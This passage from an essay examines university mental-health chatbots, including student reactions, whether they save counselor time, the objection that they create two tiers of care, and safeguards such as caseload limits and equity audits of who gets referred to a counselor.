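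In a discussion afterward, students said they valued having the chatbot at night, and some found it easier to open up to than a group of strangers. Others found it impersonal and stopped using it after it kept telling them to breathe. Several preferred the group meetings. One liked the chatbot but said the group had helped much more, because talking honestly to other people was calming in itself.

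This arrangement can hardly displace counseling at the first level, since every student using the chatbot is already seeing a person. It doesn't save counselors' time unless students who practice with the chatbot need fewer sessions. A trial could test this by giving all the groups the same therapist and only half of them the chatbot, then counting how many sessions each student needed afterward. If the chatbot shortened treatment from five sessions to four without worsening results, a center could see a quarter more students with the same staff. But the university could also use that result to justify hiring a fifth fewer counselors, so even this arrangement protects human help only if the university keeps the posts.

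Cowling and Crawford recommend a smaller role for AI, in which it explains what services exist, books appointments and helps students work out what to tell a counselor, but does not handle therapy, crisis triage or safety planning. This avoids most of the dangers described earlier, but it also gives up the symptom relief that trials have found and offers little to students who will never book an appointment.

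### The two-tier objection

Many people object to campus chatbots because they could create two tiers of care, with humans for some students and software for the rest. If students must start with a chatbot because counselors are scarce, confident students who know how the university works will keep asking for a person. Others will assume the chatbot is all the university offers and won't ask. Students who are poor, isolated or the first in their families to attend university seem more likely to be in the second group. Once these students have the chatbot, the university hears fewer complaints about the shortage of counselors, and a chatbot meant to be temporary becomes permanent.

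Some evidence supports parts of this argument. At Wake Forest, according to Laws, Hispanic and Black women were less likely than other students to know about campus resources, so they may also be less likely to know that they can ask for a counselor. In the Kai trial, the loneliest students wrote the most to the chatbot. The tiers could also exist between universities, with wealthy ones paying for counselors and poorer ones relying on chatbots. None of this proves that a chatbot makes access to counselors more unequal, but a university could easily fail to notice if it did.

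The usual reply to concerns about a two-tier system is that one already exists, since some students see a counselor and others get nothing. At the University of the Western Cape, taking Wysa away would leave thousands of students with less help and would not add any counselors. A chatbot might also direct students to services they did not know existed, which is how Wake Forest uses Wayhaven. Some students prefer software, such as the Romanian students who found a chatbot easier to confide in, and it would be odd to deny it to them because others lack a human counselor.

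I find this reply convincing for students on a waiting list today, who gain from the chatbot, but less convincing over the next ten years. It relies on the number of counselors staying fixed, but that number depends partly on what the university believes the chatbot has achieved. Later students may therefore have fewer counselors because of the chatbot.

Stepped care also gives different students different kinds of help, but few people consider that unfair, because students move up according to need. To check whether its own system works this way, a university could measure what share of chatbot users who still score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 after four weeks see a counselor within the next two weeks. It could then compare the rates by family income, race and whether the student's parents went to university. If 60% of wealthier students and 30% of poorer ones reached a counselor, the center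 would have a two-tier system, even if its policy called it stepped care.

If a university buys a chatbot instead of hiring counselors, students' records will not show the positions it left uncreated, so preventing this requires a different safeguard. Before buying a chatbot, the university could publish its hiring plan and set a maximum caseload, such as 93 clients per counselor. If the counseling center exceeded that limit, the university would have to hire, no matter how many students were using the chatbot.
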